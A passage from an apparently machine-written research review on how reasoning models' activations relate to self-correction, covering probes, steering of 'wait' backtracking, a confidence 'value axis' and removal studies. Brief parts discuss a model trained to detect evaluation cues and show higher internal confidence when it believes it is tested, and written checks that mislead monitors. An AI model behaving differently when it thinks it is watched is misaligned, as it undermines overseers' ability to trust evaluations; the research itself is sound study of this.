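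Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, make a stronger comparison, though for a different property. They studied which steps of a correct trace a model needs to reach its answer. Their probe used activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens, and had no access to anything written after the step. In five reasoning models, it classified at least 80% of steps correctly on a test where guessing scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the steps in full context, got at most 60%. ModernBERT, a small text model fine-tuned for the task, scored in between.

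They conclude that access to the text alone is probably insufficient, but one of their own results is evidence against the strong form of this claim. They ran one model's traces through a different model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and got about the same accuracy. The second model had only the text to work from, so a model of that size with a trained classifier could get the information from the text.

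Gemini had instructions but no training on labelled steps, which may explain much of its poor performance. Earlier in the study, its ranking of which steps to delete did worse than a random order in all ten combinations of model and dataset, although the random search had the advantage of trying every step. Gemini's results are therefore weak evidence about what the text contains. The study is also limited as evidence about self-correction, because Nikankin and colleagues cut off everything after the point where the trace was sufficient for the answer before they analysed it. This removed much of the checking that reasoning models do.

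Training may matter more than access to activations. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of probe with text-only methods on seven chain-of-thought tasks. Attention probes, which read activations, and TF-IDF, which uses only the frequency of words and phrases weighted by their rarity, performed slightly better than the other methods. Language models used to monitor the traces did worse on average, and the best of them had received both examples and tuning. Seven tasks are too few to rank the methods firmly, but a monitor that is only prompted also seems to be a weak baseline, however capable the underlying model.

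In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's own hidden states contain more information than another model can get from reading the same text. They prompted Llama-3.2 3B, a small model, to reason step by step. At each token of a trace, they substituted the likely alternatives, let the model finish many times, and counted the final answers to get the distribution of answers still possible at that point. In one problem about the price of a book, the answer "3% loss" became far more likely than "3% profit" once the model had sampled the word "loss".

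Zur and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict this distribution from one hidden state. Chance affects the distribution much less than it would affect a single sampled outcome. One probe used Llama's own states, and the other used those of Gemma-2 2B, a different model that had read the same text. The error, measured as KL divergence (zero for a perfect prediction), was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's. Predicting that all answers were equally likely gave 1.53.

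Llama's own states did better, but Gemma's gave about 94% of the same improvement over the uniform guess. The remaining gap could reflect information specific to Llama, or just that Gemma is smaller and computes different things from the text. The test used only ten problems and held out individual tokens, not whole problems, so a probe could have been trained on nearly identical neighbours of its test tokens. A larger reader, trained on the same labels and tested on new problems, might close the gap.

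The two studies with the stronger comparisons thus disagree somewhat about whether access to the model's own activations helps, which may be because they predict different things. Whether a solution needs a certain step depends mostly on the mathematics, which any competent reader can follow, but a particular model's final answer and whether it will write "Wait" depend on that model's quirks. If this is right, probes on a model's own states should have some advantage in predicting its corrections. *Characterizing Backtracking* compared its probes with surface features, so it did not measure their advantage over a trained language model. The same caution applies to probes that look for misbehaviour instead of mistakes.

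### Finding the step that went wrong

A correction is most valuable right after the step that ruins a solution, so it matters whether probes can find that step. Subhnil and colleagues identified such steps by experiment. From many points in a wrong trace, they let the model continue several times and recorded the share V of continuations that reached the correct answer. They then took the best value available at each step t or any later one, and defined the failing step as the first where even this best value is 10% or less:

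$$V_t^{*} = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{t : V_t^{*} \le 0.1\}$$

If a model sets up a problem correctly, then makes a sign error and builds on it, V* is high before the error and near zero from the error onward. In other wrong traces, the model could still have recovered at every point tested. On some problems, it had almost no chance of success from the start.

The probe that predicted correct answers often failed to detect traces in which a single bad step had made the correct answer unreachable. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave 81% of these traces a score of at least 0.5, rating them more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of wrong traces that were still recoverable.

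A different training design reversed this pattern. The original probe scored a random ruined trace above a random recoverable one with probability 0.76. A probe trained on the same hidden states, but with labels from the continuations, did so with probability only 0.40. The designs also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, a probe's findings depend partly on how the researcher trained it, so one shouldn't treat its score as the single measure of the model's confidence.

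No single probe found the failing step better than a rule that ignores the content and guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The rule works because failing steps come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A probe trained to point at the failing step, with the whole finished trace available, did not beat the rule in any of ten runs on the 4-billion-parameter model. Averaging five such probes did beat the rule under one of two training schemes, which suggests that they had learned a little more than trace length. On the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule every time.

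This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to use a probe to detect when a correction should come, but it doesn't prove that the signal is absent. For about half of the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels were also noisy because each was based on 4 to 16 continuations, and Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the more serious limitation. Even perfect labels would not settle whether the model uses the information, because a model can encode that a step was bad and still continue.

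### Information that the model may not use

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether models act on the correctness signal by using the probe to determine when to stop their reasoning. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 88.6% of the time with no early stopping. Stopping at the first answer that the probe scored at 0.9 or higher gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A cutoff of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered the accuracy to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy at a length where stopping with the probe gave 87.4%.

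The model therefore kept writing after its hidden states held good evidence that the answer was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use information the network encodes. Alternatively, the network may never have had this signal in a usable form, and the probe may have combined scattered information about difficulty, length and agreement with earlier answers. The stopping experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it changes when the text ends without changing the hidden states. It does show that the signal has at most limited control over when the model stops checking.

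Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, criticize the experiment on several grounds. The probe reads only the last layer, after nearly all the computation is done. MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe might detect memorized answers. The stopping test also allowed at most 10,000 tokens. When Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, 56.7% of traces exceeded that limit. This last objection seems less damaging, since the stopping test used MATH, where traces are usually much shorter.

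ChainSearch is a cleaner test. A model with only 3 million parameters, trained from scratch, has to combine six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might first multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, which leaves no way to the target. It then writes BACK to restore the earlier numbers, multiplies 10 by 50 and subtracts 75. BACK marks every backtrack, and software can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable from any state, so the labels need no judge model or keywords.

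Early in the trace, probes already predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The high late figure is expected because the model has written most of the solution by then. The result does not show that the probes used information missing from the text, because each line of a ChainSearch trace lists the remaining numbers, and the labeling software could determine from those numbers alone whether the target could still be reached.

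Nwadike and colleagues then tested whether the network's behaviour depends on the directions they had found. They steered the network along these directions, and along others they had optimized to make correct answers more likely, at many positions, layers and strengths. In the main test on attention heads, the most favourable setting corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Steering all 22 heads along the probe's direction corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

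A probe could read correctness well, but steering the model with that signal did not make it more correct. This is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't necessarily reveal a mechanism, though the model is tiny and the task narrow. It is weaker evidence that the network ignores the signal, because steering toward "on the right track" doesn't supply the right next calculation and might even make the model less likely to leave a dead end. For self-correction, it matters more whether steering toward "dead end" produces BACK. Steering did change how often the model wrote BACK, but it did not consistently improve the reasoning.

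## Steering studies: internal signals that start or stop self-correction

Nwadike and colleagues steered a tiny model along directions derived from labels for right and wrong answers, not from backtracking. Other researchers have run a more direct experiment on models with billions of parameters, steering along directions associated with self-correction and counting how often the model backtracks.

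### A direction from the sentence before the turn

Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They collected its answers to 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences that backtracked. They then computed a direction by averaging the layer-10 activations from shortly before those sentences and subtracting the average for sentences in general. The direction worked best when it came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually the beginning of the previous sentence. In the invented trace, the model writes "17 × 24 = 398" at roughly that point.

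Next they added the direction at various strengths and measured what share of the model's words were "wait" or "hmm":

| Strength | Direction from 12 tokens before the backtrack | Direction from the start of the backtrack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| 12 | 52.4% | 10.3% |
| 15 | 19.4% | 1.5% |

The middle rows of the table are better evidence of self-correction than the 52% peak, because a text in which every second word is "wait" or "hmm" isn't correcting anything. In one example, the model was asked for the largest prime factor of 1011. With moderate steering, it wrote "Wait, 1011 divided by 3 is 337", which is right and leads to the answer. With stronger steering, it wrote that it was confused and went in circles, making claims such as "1011 is 1+1+1". The keywords' precision against GPT-4o's labels also fell, from 63% without steering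 to 48% at strength 12.

Ward and colleagues repeated the procedure with activations from the base model as it processed the same traces. The new direction was similar to the old one (cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) and steered the reasoning model about as well. But neither direction ever made the base model write "wait". Apparently the base model already computes something at these positions, and fine-tuning connected it to backtracking.

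The base model did not itself backtrack, but its activations still yielded a usable direction. Since the base model had only the text to work from, the text before the backtracking must have contained signs of whatever that direction represents, perhaps in tentative wording.

It is unclear what the direction represents. The logit lens showed that it does not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so later layers must process it first. Directions from later layers do raise those scores, but they steer less well. The layer-10 direction works poorly as a probe because it is present in much of the model's ordinary text, often with no backtrack following, and some backtracks happen without it. Ward, Lin and colleagues wrote in a summary on the Alignment Forum that they had tested whether the direction represents something like "uncertainty", with inconclusive results. They suggest in their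 paper that it is one of several signals that act together, which would explain why weak steering did so little.

In ChainSearch, probing worked and steering did not. Here steering works, but the direction would make a poor alarm.

### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

If several signals act together, a search for one direction will miss most of them. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for many signals at once in the same pair of models. They trained a crosscoder, a small network that learns a single dictionary of directions, called features, for both models. Adding up a few of these features approximately reproduces any given hidden state. Because the models share a dictionary, it also shows which features belong to the base model, the reasoning model or both. Their crosscoder had 32,768 features and read the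 residual stream after layer 15.

To find the relevant features, they scored how much each one contributed to M, the total probability that the next token is some spelling of "wait". The exact method would be to set one feature to zero, run the network again and see how much M falls, but this takes a forward pass for every feature. They used an approximation that handles all of them at once:

$$\hat m_j = f_j\,\big(v_j \cdot \nabla_h M\big)$$

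Here f_j is the activity of feature j, v_j is its direction, and ∇_h M describes how M responds to a tiny change in the hidden state h. If a feature has an activity of 2 and each unit adds 0.03 to the probability of "wait", its score is 0.06. A negative score means that the feature makes "wait" less likely. Troitskii and colleagues averaged each feature's score over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

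The promoting features were mostly active on words such as "wait" and "But", in passages where the model was backtracking or checking. The suppressing features were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of a stretch of reasoning, and another on final answers. More of the suppressing features than the promoting ones existed only in the reasoning model, so fine-tuning may have taught the model both when to write "wait" and when to leave it out. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this way of sorting features is imperfect.

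They then steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, using a single prompt that asks for three primes that sum to 100. Increasing a promoting feature often produced strings like "WaitWait", and decreasing it removed "Wait". Their best guess is that these features simply contribute to producing the word itself. Other features changed the kind of reasoning. One made the model return to its initial approach, one made it repeat "I don't know", and one made it bring up irrelevant facts. Steering with another feature in one direction led the model to conclude, and steering in the opposite direction led it to look for further possibilities.

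A single prompt can't show how steering affects accuracy, so the researchers also tested four features on 100 competition problems from MATH500, all ones where the model had written "wait". Without steering, the model had solved 81. They added one feature at a time during the first 100 tokens. With three features that suppress "wait", the model solved 84, 81 and 79, differences that could easily be chance. With a feature that promotes "wait", it solved only 61, so more "waits" evidently don't mean more successful corrections.

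All four features made the traces longer, by 21% to 45% at the median. This is surprising for features that suppress "wait". They may lead the model to correct itself using other phrases, such as "Let me get back to the main point". If so, scoring features by a single word would select some that suppress the word but not the behaviour.

Features like these may not track reasoning at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders, which learn the same kind of dictionary for a single model. They picked features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the remaining features, they used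 a language model to write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. By their criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues' tests included the distilled 8-billion-parameter model that Troitskii and colleagues used, though with a different dictionary and layer. Their criteria are strict, since a single feature has to track the reasoning through every paraphrase, and they accept that reasoning may be spread across many features. Their criticism also applies less directly to features chosen for their effect on the next word. But labels such as "uncertainty" are based on one steered prompt and the examples that activate a feature most, which seems like too little evidence.

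### Confidence as a cause of turning back

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) asked whether Qwen3-8B internally tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed. Such a signal would be similar to value in reinforcement learning, which is the reward expected from a situation onward.

To find such a direction, Jiang and colleagues needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The only feedback is +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the rule and applies it on the first try in the next paragraph, as in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Success is assured once the dash appears. The researchers ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and, for each one, subtracted the average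 hidden state before the dash from the average after it. The value axis is the mean of these differences at layer 21.

With 25 new rules, the axis distinguished words before the decisive one from words after it with an AUROC above 0.95. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly encode position. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may have included irrelevant components. Results on unrelated tasks are more convincing. On programming problems, correct code scored higher than the same code with its lines shuffled or its variable names obscured, and somewhat higher than code with subtle bugs.

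The model then solved 455 AIME problems ten times each. Solutions with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on" scored lower on the value axis than solutions of the same length without one, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase. This drop is an average, so it doesn't show how often the score drops without such a phrase following, which anyone building an alarm would need to know.

Steering toward high value reduced the share of solutions with backtracking, and steering toward low value increased it. Both also changed the model's own forecasts. With high-value steering, the model answered "yes" more often when asked whether a half-finished solution would turn out correct. It answered "yes" less often when asked whether the solution would turn out incorrect, so the axis does not just make the model say "yes".

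Cheng and colleagues found much the same in three 32-billion-parameter models, using the confidence direction they had built from the models' ratings. When they added it once, at the last token of a proposed answer, the probability that the next token was a backtracking word fell by 0.22 to 0.34. Subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36 to 0.42. They also built a second direction from the difference between final answers and earlier proposals. It controlled backtracking about as well but had little effect on the confidence rating, and it was nearly perpendicular to the confidence direction, so at least two different signals can control backtracking. Judging by the logit lens, the confidence direction is associated with meanings such as "questionable" and "flawless", while the second is closer to the words "But" and "However".

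When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after an intermediate proposal, steering toward higher confidence shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering toward lower confidence lengthened it by about 2,500. Weak steering from the start shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but it also removed some useful checks, and Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

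*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues the opposite, that uncertainty can lead to self-correction only once the model has put it into words. It calls unspoken uncertainty "informationally inert" because a model generates each token only from the tokens before it. Cheng and colleagues' single-token steering is a direct counterexample, because the text stayed the same and only a hidden state changed. The argument also ignores that the next token depends on what the network computes from the text, including any estimate of its own confidence.

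Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with inserting confident sentences into the reasoning traces. Steering lowered the probability of a backtracking word far more, but adding a confident sentence after the proposal was better at getting the model to finish reasoning soon afterward. Written confidence therefore has a strong effect too, possibly because every later position can draw on the added sentence.

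### Confidence that training has shifted

If internal confidence can stop a model from checking its work, it matters whether training can raise that confidence for an irrelevant reason. Jiang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. They trained each of 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Nothing in the training referred to confidence or the value axis.

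Before training, the preferred word had the highest value in its list in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it had the highest value in 36.2%. The word's value also rose in ordinary sentences that contained it, by about 25 times as much as other words' values.

The researchers then gave 20 of these models programming problems and asked them to use a particular word in function and variable names. When that word was the preferred one, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes). Other words had no such effect. In 11 models that had learned to avoid a word, using that word made the code longer and more heavily commented. Steering along the value axis changes code in the same way, and higher value gives terser solutions.

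One published pair of solutions illustrates the risk. The problem is to find when the last of several ants falls off a plank. Asked to use its preferred word, "vase", a model wrote a short function without comments that mixed up the two walking directions. For an ant walking left from position 3 on a plank of length 10, the function computes a time of 7 instead of 3. Asked to use "candle", the same model explained its reasoning in comments and got the directions right. A single pair can't show that preferred words cause errors, but explaining less could plausibly leave an error uncaught.

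A variable's name doesn't affect whether the code works. If the word "vase" raised the model's confidence, it did so for a reason unrelated to correctness, and that reason appears nowhere in the code or its comments. A reader can see the word, but without knowing about the training would have no reason to connect it with the missing comments. Because high value also suppresses backtracking, a word like this might lead a model to skip a correction it would otherwise have made.

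Two steps in this argument are untested. Jiang and colleagues measured comments and length in this experiment, not self-correction. Their results are consistent with the value axis being the cause, but don't prove it. In training, the preferred word made up the models' whole answer, so the models might have learned to associate it with brevity. A stricter test would be to keep the word, steer the value back down, and check whether the comments return.

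Another of their measurements is closer to the example of the coding agent that leaves a test file alone. They used a model other researchers had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign that it was being evaluated. The value measured just before the model replied was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for evaluation prompts than for deployment prompts. Before that training, there was almost no gap. So a cue that the model is being tested can shift the same signal that affects backtracking, though the experiment did not examine whether the shift changed any corrections.

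### Verifying an answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a 3-billion-parameter model that they trained on number puzzles verifies its answers. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, marking each failure with "(not 28)", and ends with "(this works)" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20. Because the format never varies, the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear.

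Linear probes at the position just before the verdict distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with over 90% accuracy in nearly all layers. Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states could reverse the verdict, so that the model marked an attempt as successful when it had no solution, or rejected a correct one. Lee and colleagues then searched the attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, for the source of the signal. They found that 33 of the model's 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct result. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, made the model reject correct solutions almost every time and keep searching.

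In this model, verification appears to consist largely of comparing the result with the target. Anyone reading the text can make the same comparison and predict the verdict. The experiment doesn't show what prompts a check, because the model checks every attempt. In an open-ended trace, the timing of checks isn't fixed, so a hidden trigger could influence it.

A larger, general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters reacted differently. With the relevant heads switched off, it often rejected a correct solution and then corrected itself, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a larger verification circuit. If the heads were off only while the model produced the verdict, as in their main experiment, the model may also have been correcting text to which it assigned a low probability.

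In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that a model can evaluate an answer before anyone asks it to. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions without a chain of thought, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. The model accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Its hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the request to verify, was a better predictor of which errors it would catch than its stated confidence. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at that line break recovered the model's ability to detect errors. They suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but an experiment on trivia answers without written reasoning can't show this.

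### From a steered model to an ordinary one

Steering a model along a direction can produce "Wait" even if that direction isn't what produces it in ordinary traces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the main danger, which is hidden pathways. These are parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context, but become active and affect behaviour under an intervention. A large push toward low confidence could produce "Wait" by activating a hidden pathway that no ordinary trace uses.

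In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and found that interventions optimized to produce a desired answer tended to use them. In GPT-2, an older small model, the planted pathway accounted for nearly all the successes of one common method until Liu added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. The steering studies are less prone to this problem because they take their directions from averages or dictionaries instead of searching for whatever works. But a large enough push in even a sensible direction can take the network outside its normal range.

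In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the size of effective steering pushes with the size of natural changes at the same layer. In two models performing simple language tasks, the effective pushes were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change. When the researchers reduced the pushes to natural size, they had very little effect.

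By that standard, the studies of self-correction differ a lot. In the MATH500 test, Troitskii and colleagues added a vector one and a half times as long as the hidden state. Jiang and colleagues tested pushes of up to half the average length of a hidden state, and the strongest sometimes produced broken output. Cheng and colleagues' main test used a much gentler push, adding the average difference between high- and low-confidence states once, which is a change of roughly natural size. Even without steering, a state's position along their direction was moderately correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. This is the best evidence here that ordinary variation in confidence affects whether a model backtracks. Cheng and colleagues still caution that models may not naturally use the direction to the extent that steering does.

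When Ward and colleagues added random noise to the activations, the model also wrote "wait" more often, and its text seemed to remain coherent. The effect was small compared with that of their backtracking direction, so noise can't explain their main result. But it suggests that a reasoning model may write "wait" more often after almost any disturbance to its activations. If so, a modest increase is weak evidence about what a direction represents.

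Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows what stronger evidence would look like. They trained a model to write down a changing state step by step, then altered its internal record of the current state without changing the text. The model applied the next operation to the altered state in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the version of the task, compared with about 2% for edits along random directions. The model was clearly using the edited value as the current state. An equivalent test for self-correction would alter the network's internal estimate of 17 × 24 and check whether the model then "corrects" the total to the altered estimate. The steering studies above count turns or verdicts, which many different internal changes could produce.

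Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Ward's and Troitskii's groups studied the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the value axis comes mainly from another model of that size. Cheng and colleagues' models are four times larger but still far from the leading systems. Their results agree with those for the value axis, which is encouraging because the two studies built their directions from very different data.

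### Prepared early, but often visible in the text

Of the three senses in which a trigger can be hidden, these results best support the claim that the network prepares a correction before it writes the word announcing it. Ward and colleagues' direction came from the previous sentence and worked without directly promoting "wait", and the reading on the value axis falls just before a turn. How often these signals cause the turns in ordinary traces remains uncertain.

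The steering results give little support to the claim that a reader of the text could not have predicted the correction. None of these experiments tested whether a capable reader could predict it. In Lee and colleagues' puzzles, the necessary numbers are visible in the text, and Ward and colleagues' direction was present in a model that had only read the text. The preferred words may be an exception, because their effect depends on training that the text does not show.

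It is harder to judge whether models give false reasons for their corrections. In the example with 1011, the researchers added a direction to the model's activations, and the model wrote "Wait" followed by correct arithmetic. A monitor would take the arithmetic as the reason the model changed course, although the steering had made such changes more likely. But the model might have changed course anyway, and it could hardly be expected to report the added direction. The experiment with preferred words is closer to normal use because nobody intervenes while the model writes. To extend it to self-correction, researchers could have those models solve AIME problems about grapefruit and count how many errors they leave uncorrected.

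## Removal studies: whether written self-correction changes the answer

Steering can make a model backtrack more or less, but the steering studies mostly left open whether backtracking improves the answer. A more direct test is to remove some of the backtracking and measure accuracy. *Backtracking is Decorative*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describes such a test on models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing the internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halved how often the models backtracked, but they reached the right answer as often as before. The result held across several model families, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

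### A circuit with four parts

The paper also maps the circuit that produces a backtrack, though only in one model. The circuit consists of a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the word that signals the backtrack. In the invented trace, the sensor might respond to the end of a calculation and the evaluator to a problem with 398. The gate would combine these signals, and the actuator would raise the score of "Wait".

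The base model already has the sensor, the evaluator and the actuator, so reinforcement learning adds only the gate. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning seemed to connect a signal already in the base model to backtracking.

The gate is spread over many directions in the residual stream. Intervening on many of them at once can reproduce its effect, but steering along only a few can't. This seems to conflict with the steering studies, where steering along a single direction was enough to produce "Wait". The results could both be right if steering along that direction changes one of the gate's inputs, such as the evaluator's signal.

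How the gate combines its inputs depends on the subject matter. A framework registered before testing correctly predicted the gate's sign in every domain tried. The sign presumably determines whether a bad evaluation makes a turn more or less likely. If it differs between domains, a monitor can't treat "Wait" as a sign of doubt in every domain.

### Checks after the answer is settled

Removing backtracks would do little harm if many of them came after the model had settled on its answer. An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, suggests this is common on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The experimenter cut each trace at successive points and added a cue that made the model answer at once. An answer counted as settled from the first point where this forced answer was correct and stayed correct. For most of the problems the model solved, this happened by about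 halfway through the trace, and the median point was around 30% of the way through.

The experimenter then looked for what makes the model stop. A few late layers controlled the marker that ends the reasoning, and layer 27 of 28 alone contributed about 40% of the marker's score. To find out what these layers respond to, the experimenter copied the sentence stating the final answer into the middle of the trace. When the sentence was inserted after the answer had settled, the end marker became the most likely next token in 94% of traces. This happened in only 8% of traces when the sentence contained a different number, and in 16% when the right number was inserted before the answer had settled. The model apparently stops when the text states an answer that matches one it has already computed. Disabling four of the late feed-forward blocks left the text coherent, but the model could no longer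 stop.

A model like this can keep checking just because it has not yet written the sentence that would end its reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify another possible cause of redundant steps. When a model reads a question, it forms a quick guess that it may never write down. If its later reasoning conflicts with this guess, the conflict can trigger more checks. In that case, a bad guess would be causing the checks, and the written steps could be sound.

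The halfway figure does not show whether earlier corrections matter. It covers only problems that the model solved, and a trace in which a late correction fixed the answer would count as settling late. Grade-school problems also give a model few chances to make mistakes. But the same stopping mechanism and a large surplus of reasoning also appeared in two bigger models, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, and on harder problems.

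### Blocking the word "wait"

Wang and colleagues removed self-correction at the level of the text. They blocked "wait" and 16 other words by giving every token that contains one of them a very low score. The table gives the accuracy of three models on mathematics competitions, in percent, before and after blocking:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
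| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

The traces became 13% to 31% shorter. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and every model attempted each problem five times, so a change of two points is three answers out of 150. Most of the differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret. The scoring may have favoured blocking slightly, because Wang and colleagues marked a trace wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing, and shorter traces are less likely to reach that limit.

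A model can keep checking its work without these words, as in the example of the rejected false root. The experiment therefore tests whether models need the words, but only partly tests whether they need to check their work.

Blocking the keywords did lower accuracy in some models. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained by distillation on the output of other models, lost more accuracy as the problems got harder, with drops of more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from, and that removing the keywords disrupts it. That is plausible, but these models are also smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model they were compared with, and size might matter as much as training. The blocked words also include "now", "any" and "other", so some of the loss may be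 unrelated to self-correction. In Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, blocking shortened the traces on one benchmark by 60% and lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%.

### Steps that the answer does not depend on

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, added "The final result is", and measured how much the changes affected the probability of the answer the model gave after its full trace.

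A check needs a second test, though. If a trace already contains the correct total of 408, spoiling a later check of that total may change nothing, even if the model would have relied on the check had the total been wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. Their true-thinking score (TTS) averages the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C, s) - P(y^*\mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C', s) - P(y^*\mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

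Here y* is the answer after the full trace, s is the step, C is everything before that step, and a prime marks a version with changed numbers. Suppose changing the numbers in the check lowers the probability of 408 from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is then (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26, and nearly all of it comes from the test with altered earlier steps.

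Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect decorative, and count those that score 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B and over 30% of those by Kimi-K2.6 scored that low. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In an online summary of an earlier version, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that about 12% of self-verification steps were decorative for one model and 21% for another. Most checks therefore had some measurable effect, but a step can score above 0.005 and still hardly matter. For the first of those models, the average score of all steps on AIME problems was only about 0.03.

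The score seems to identify steps that matter. A 120-billion-parameter model kept most of its accuracy on MATH when Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave it the rest. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps instead.

In some cases where researchers had altered numbers in the earlier steps, the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer. Steering the hidden states at the check, along a direction from low-scoring toward high-scoring steps, recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. The written check had contained information that the model could have used but didn't. A monitor that accepts a correct check as proof of checking would miss these failures, although it's unclear how often they happen when nobody has altered the earlier steps.

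Forcing an answer right after a step is a poor way to measure the value of a change of direction in the reasoning. A sentence such as "Wait, let me try this another way" affects the answer through what the model writes next, and forcing an answer stops the model from writing it. The method is better suited to calculations and completed checks.

Altering a step can also change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. When they changed a digit in one step, the model's next result followed the change in only 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time.

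Taken alone, this suggests that the model often had the answer independently of the written steps. But when Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely, it openly corrected the inserted error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand, as in "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212". In another 13.3%, it gave the right answer without acknowledging that it had ignored its own steps.

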